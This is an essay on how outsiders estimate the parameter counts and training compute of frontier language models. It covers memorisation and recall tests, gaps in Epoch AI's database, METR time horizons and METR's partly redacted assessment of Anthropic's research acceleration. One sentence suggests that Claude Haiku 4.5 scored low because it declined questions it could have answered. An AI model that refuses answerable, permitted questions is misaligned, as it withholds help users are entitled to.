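A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to predict each word, so it shouldn't remember more than a dense model with the same total. Its dense-equivalent size can serve as a lower bound on its total parameters. To allow for error, Nikolić halves the estimate from the curve. The pairwise test gives a second bound, the size of the largest dense model that the mixture-of-experts model clearly beats. The final bound is the higher of the two.

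Nikolić reports valid lower bounds for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models tested, ranging from 11% to 86% of the true size. The 86% result, for WizardLM-2 8x22B, is doubtful. Nikolić compares a bound of 151 billion parameters with a true size of 176 billion, which is 8 × 22 billion and so counts the parameters shared by the eight experts eight times. The model is built on Mixtral 8x22B, which Li lists at 141 billion. By that figure the bound is too high, so the method succeeded for 15 of the 16 models, and the highest valid bound is 60% of the true size.

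The estimates before halving also test the geometric-mean rule, which gives total and active parameters a weight of 0.5 each. The last column shows the weight total parameters would need to match Nikolić's estimate, with the remainder going to active parameters.

| Model | Total | Active | Geometric mean | Nikolić's dense equivalent | Weight of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 179 billion | 667 billion | 0.88 |
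| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 158 billion | 434 billion | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 82 billion | 156 billion | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 72 billion | 90 billion | 0.59 |
| ERNIE 4.5 300B-A47B | 300 billion | 47 billion | 119 billion | 89 billion | 0.34 |

The rule's estimates are too low for four of the five models, by a factor of up to 3.7. This is expected for a memory test, in which total parameters should count for more, but their weight varies so much that no single formula fits. The figures for Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also exceed the size of the largest dense model used for the curve.

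Both methods give low figures for the last two models. Li's line gives 83 billion parameters for Qwen3-235B-A22B and 73 billion for ERNIE, close to Nikolić's 90 and 89 billion. Since the two tests use completely different material, these models probably remember unusually little for their total size. Their training text is one possible reason.

### Closed models and the case of GPT-4.1

Nikolić's highest lower bound for a closed model is 433 billion parameters, for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both get 405 billion, the size of the largest dense model available for comparison. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all get 111 billion.

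Nikolić infers from these equal bounds that OpenAI may have stopped increasing the size of its models. The results for open models don't support such a strong conclusion. Four of these models also have a bound of 111 billion, but their true sizes range from 397 billion to 1 trillion. Three models with the same bound could easily differ in size by a factor of two or more.

The two methods can disagree about which of two models is larger. Li's line gives 28 billion parameters for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 78 billion for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nikolić's curve gives 99 billion for Haiku 4.5 and 51 billion for 3.5 Haiku. Haiku 4.5 answers fewer of the factual questions than 3.5 Haiku. If it declined some that it could have answered, that would explain the low estimate from Li's line.

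Li estimates that GPT-4.1 has about 2.2 trillion parameters, while Nikolić estimates at least 111 billion, about a twentieth as many. Both can be right because Li's figure is for the total and Nikolić's is a minimum, which is often far below the total in mixture-of-experts models. Differences between the tests may also widen the gap. GPT-4.1's tendency to guess raises its score when wrong answers aren't penalized, and Li's estimate falls to 1.2 trillion with a one-point penalty. If OpenAI trained the model to avoid reciting books, that would lower Nikolić's figure.

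However, a bound of 111 billion would be only 5% of 2.2 trillion, while every open model had a bound of at least 11% of its true size. If GPT-4.1 resembles them, it has at most about 1 trillion parameters. Li's 90% prediction interval starts at 0.68 trillion, so a total between roughly 0.7 and 1 trillion would fit both sets of results.

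## How missing figures distort the tracking of capability trends

Outsiders charting the growth of leading models have to combine published parameter counts with leaks, remarks by executives and estimates as loose as those for GPT-4.1. The trend they find depends heavily on which of these sources they accept.

### Frontier model sizes from GPT-1 to 2026

The table lists some of the most capable closed models of each period and some of the largest open-weight ones. GPT-1's size and the estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are from Erdil. The estimates for GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 are Li's revised recall-based figures, with 90% prediction intervals in brackets.

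| Released | Model | Total parameters | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GPT-1 | 117 million | Published |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | Published |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion | Leaked |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 200 billion (100–400 billion) | Estimated |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 400 billion | Estimated |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | Published |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | Published |
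| February 2025 | Grok 3 | 3 trillion | Stated by Elon Musk |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 3 trillion | Stated by Elon Musk |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | Published |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.8 trillion (0.6–5.8 trillion) | Estimated |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion (1.5–15.1 trillion) | Estimated |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Published |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion (1.1–11 trillion) | Estimated |
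| Mid-2026 | Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | Stated by Elon Musk |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Published |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | – | Not published |

Parameter counts grew about 1,500-fold in the two years from GPT-1 to GPT-3. If the leaked figure for GPT-4 is right, they then grew tenfold in less than three years, or 2.3-fold per year. After GPT-4, the growth rate depends on which figures are used.

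| Figures used | Comparison | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Published only | GPT-3 to Kimi K3 | 1.6-fold |
| Published only | Llama 3.1 405B to Kimi K3 | 2.6-fold |
| Leak, then estimate | GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 | 1.4-fold (0.9-fold to 2-fold) |
| Estimates at both ends | GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 | 1.9-fold |

The range in the third row reflects only Li's interval for GPT-5.5. At the lower end, OpenAI's models shrank by about 6% a year, and at the upper end they doubled in size every year. The last row replaces the leaked size of GPT-4 with Li's estimate of 620 billion parameters. Using one method for both models cancels out any error that affects them equally, but each estimate is still uncertain by a factor of three.

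Much of the rapid growth in published parameter counts since 2024 comes from models catching up with GPT-4's reported size. Llama 3.1 405B, released 16 months after GPT-4, had less than a quarter of GPT-4's reported parameter count, while Kimi K3 has about 1.6 times GPT-4's reported count. A chart of published sizes would also leave out the apparent shrinkage of closed models in 2024, because only estimates show it.

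Growth estimates also depend on the starting point. *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026), by the market research firm Omdia, estimates that the largest models have grown by only around 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021. At that rate, sizes would have risen by 28% in five years. This figure and the 2.6-fold growth in the table can both be correct, because Omdia's estimate starts from a peak and the table starts from a fairly small open model.

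### Why the missing sizes bias a trend

Developers withhold the sizes of their strongest models and publish those of weaker ones, sometimes within the same company, as OpenAI did with o3 and gpt-oss-120b. The strongest models may be unusually large, unusually well trained or both. Model sizes are very probably what statisticians call "missing not at random", meaning that the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after allowing for everything else in the data. Values missing at random would make a fitted trend less precise, but this kind of gap can make it systematically wrong.

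A made-up example shows the effect. Four open models have published sizes and benchmark scores:

| Open model | Total parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 billion | 130 |
| B | 200 billion | 133 |
| C | 500 billion | 137 |
| D | 1 trillion | 140 |

These data points lie exactly on a line, with the score rising by 10 for each tenfold increase in size. Now suppose a closed developer has better data and training methods, so its models follow the same slope but score 8 points higher at every size. The line gives a score of 143 at 2 trillion parameters, so the developer's model of that size scores 143 + 8 = 151.

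An outsider who knows only the score and uses the line would estimate a size of 10<sup>(151 − 140)/10</sup> ≈ 12.6 trillion parameters, about six times the true size. An outsider who knows only the true size would predict a score of 143 instead of 151.

The error gets worse when the outsider studies change over time. A year later, the closed developer releases another 2-trillion-parameter model, which scores 156, a rise due entirely to better training. The line now gives an estimate of 39.8 trillion parameters. The outsider would wrongly conclude that the developer had tripled the size of its model.

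Adding a hundred more open models would fix the position of the open models' line more exactly, but it would make the outsider more confident in the wrong answer. The only remedy is information about closed models, such as the true sizes of a few, which would show how far they lie from the line. Li's recall test is less prone to this problem than a general benchmark, because better training methods have done little to improve recall at a fixed size. But it also relies on a line fitted to open models, so its estimates would be wrong for closed models that had learned from different text.

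### How Epoch AI's database handles the gaps

The main public record of model sizes and training compute is Epoch AI's database, which Epoch AI describes as covering more than 3,200 machine-learning systems since 1950. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the staff take figures from publications where they can. Otherwise they estimate training compute from the model's architecture and training data, or from the hardware and how long it ran. Each record has a label for its uncertainty:

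- **Confident:** within a factor of 3 of the true value, in either direction.
- **Likely:** within a factor of 10.
- **Speculative:** within a factor of 30.

Epoch AI redefined the labels as 90% confidence intervals in 2025, according to its *Changelog*, so about one value in ten should fall outside the range given for it.

Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's training compute at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a range of 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁸, and GPT-5's at 6.6 × 10²⁵, with a range of 2.2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁷. It labels both estimates speculative. The central figures differ almost eightfold, but the ranges overlap so much that GPT-5 could easily have used more compute than Grok 4. Even a confident estimate can leave it unclear whether a model exceeds a legal threshold. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 has a central estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but its range extends to 1.2 × 10²⁵, just above the European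 threshold.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that pace, a 30-fold error equals about two years of growth. Independent errors of this size would partly cancel out over many models, but errors in the same direction would tilt the trend if they mainly affected the newest closed models.

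Many recent closed models have no training compute estimate at all. In the spring 2026 data behind Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, training compute is blank for at least 18 closed American models released from November 2025 to April 2026. They include GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7. Some older closed models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, do have estimates. Coverage is much better for open models from the same months. DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and two versions of Kimi K2 have estimates, though GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6 do not.

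Some of these records are labelled "likely" but give no compute figure, so the label doesn't show that an estimate exists. The gaps also make it unclear which training run is the largest. In mid-2026 or later, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run. If the fivefold trend had continued, the largest run a year later would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Either growth stalled or, more probably, developers did larger runs that outsiders couldn't measure. Hidden runs would fit the decline in disclosure that the Foundation Model Transparency Index recorded between 2024 and 2025.

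Omissions from the database carry over into forecasts based on it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold that California and New York now use, by 2028. This was a median estimate, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148, and the paper named selection effects in the underlying data as a limitation. Epoch AI notes that its own projections tend to undercount models once a threshold falls far behind the frontier, because smaller models are less likely to be notable or well documented. The database therefore misses weaker models that attract little attention, as well as some of the strongest, whose details are kept secret.

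### Tracking progress without sizes

Researchers can track how fast AI is improving by measuring performance instead of inputs. The two best-known measures are the ECI and the time horizon from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models. All such measures still depend partly on developers.

| Measure | What developers have to supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute estimate | Active parameters and training tokens, or chips, running time and speed | Missing for many recent closed models |
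| ECI | Access to the model, or their own scores on at least four benchmarks | Doesn't show why a score rose |
| METR time horizon | Access to the model, so that it can attempt long tasks | Too few tasks hard enough for the best models |

The time horizon shows the steepest trend. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR originally found the horizon doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold per year. For models released in 2024 and 2025, it doubled about every three and a half months, or grew roughly tenfold per year.

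METR's measure estimates a model's ability by finding which tasks it can and can't do, which becomes difficult when there are few tasks it can't do. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it hard to set an upper bound on its ability. An apparent acceleration in capability could then be a statistical artefact. The tasks are also well defined and easy to check, unlike much of people's work.

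Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures of capability. It fitted curves with steady and accelerating growth to past results, then compared how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the study attributes to reasoning models. The analysis did not require parameter counts, and developers openly say which models reason before answering. If the cause had been an undisclosed change in model size or training data, the study could not have identified it in this way.

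Some observers use revenue as a further substitute, reasoning that customers pay for what models can do. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But much of this acceleration comes from the changing mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold per year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company grows faster.

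### The four-month gap between open and closed models

Open-weight and closed models both have ECI scores, so the gap between them can be measured without knowing their sizes. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

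The time lag and the score gap can give different impressions because the frontier moves in jumps. GPT-5.5 came out more than eight months after GPT-5. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in this comparison, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Kimi K3 later scored within about a point of GPT-5.5, which had come out 12 weeks before it. Any single lag depends greatly on the release dates of a few models, so the average lag is more informative.

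The lag also varies by skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills, where the best open model was Zhipu's GLM-5.3. If open-weight developers optimise harder for benchmarks, as some evidence suggests, the lag in practical use may be longer than either figure.

The comparison covers only models with published scores, so it understates how far open models trail the leading companies if those companies' strongest models are unreleased. If a company's staff use a new model for three months before its launch, an open model that matches it four months after launch is seven months behind the staff's first use. If a company withheld its best model entirely, its progress would appear to slow, and the measured lag would shrink while the real lag grew.

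A different kind of evidence is needed to see past the launch date, and in 2026 one company let outsiders examine it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR interviewed about 15 employees, reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and took no payment. It received benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

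METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The part of the evidence that readers can see rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI:

1. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time. It dated unreleased models by when most employees gained access to them, which put them on the same timeline as public ones.
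2. It compared the rate of increase since October 2025 with the earlier rate. The ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
3. It repeated the analysis with other assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. The ratio then ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

Including every developer's models in the fit lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR said the reason might be that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models were less tuned to benchmarks than others.

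Including the newest unreleased models raised the ratio from an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to METR's 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz notes that one could argue from the public models alone that Claude Mythos was a single step up and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The additional scores make that argument much harder to defend.

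METR was also confident, based on internal data, that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, which outsiders could only have guessed. It subjectively estimated that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made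 METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

A company has a plausible reason to withhold estimates of how much each new method helped, since they would show rivals where to look. The figures most useful for explaining progress are therefore the ones a company has most reason to hide. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

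In a second case, Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. In the private version, Brinsa reports, the central estimate was just below 2, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public statement was not false, but a reader would hardly have inferred from it that the estimate was so close to 2.

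### Dividing progress between scale and methods

The view that parameter counts no longer matter for tracking capability is largely right when it comes to measuring the pace of progress. Users and regulators care about what a model can do, which benchmarks and time horizons measure directly. Size has also become a poor guide to capability, since DeepSeek gained 13 ECI points with no meaningful change in parameters. Neither METR's assessment nor Epoch AI's study of acceleration used model sizes.

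The opposing view is that the causes of progress matter for forecasting, and different causes can produce identical scores. If the step up at Claude Mythos came mainly from a much larger model, progress should slow again, because each such increase needs more chips, memory and money, and a developer can't easily repeat it every few months. If the step came from better methods, the faster pace could last, and rivals could match it without building larger models.

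Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple formula for this division:

effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier.

The multiplier represents better algorithms and designs. A multiplier of 3 means that a model performs as if its developer had used the old methods with three times the compute. Because compute is multiplied by this number, the growth rates of the two add up on a logarithmic scale. If compute and methods each used to contribute one unit of growth per year, doubling the total from two to four while compute still contributes one requires methods to contribute three, so progress in methods has to triple. If methods had contributed two units and compute one, doubling the total from three to six would require methods to contribute five, which is 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times.

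This calculation is possible only for someone who knows how fast training compute grew. METR knew, and most outsiders don't.

Even with that figure, a second kind of compute remains hidden. Developers also use chips to test ideas before the main training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them proportionally more chips, and that METR's 80% therefore credits AI with too much. One model of research that Tadepalli uses is

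progress in methods ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>.

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% puts AI's own contribution at about 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half. The objection is reasonable, but it depends on how much Anthropic would have wanted to increase its research compute. The actual increase would be better evidence.

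Training compute is more useful than a parameter count for dividing progress in this way, because it reflects both the active parameters and the amount of training text. Total parameters mainly show how much a model can store, which compute doesn't. They also allow clean comparisons. For example, DeepSeek's seven V3 versions were all the same size, so growth in size could not explain their rising scores.

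Developers could supply much of what is missing without revealing the size of any model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: how much of AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company allocates its compute. If several companies regularly published their compute allocation, with research separated from final training runs, outsiders could use the figures to test Tadepalli's argument. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway through the assessment.
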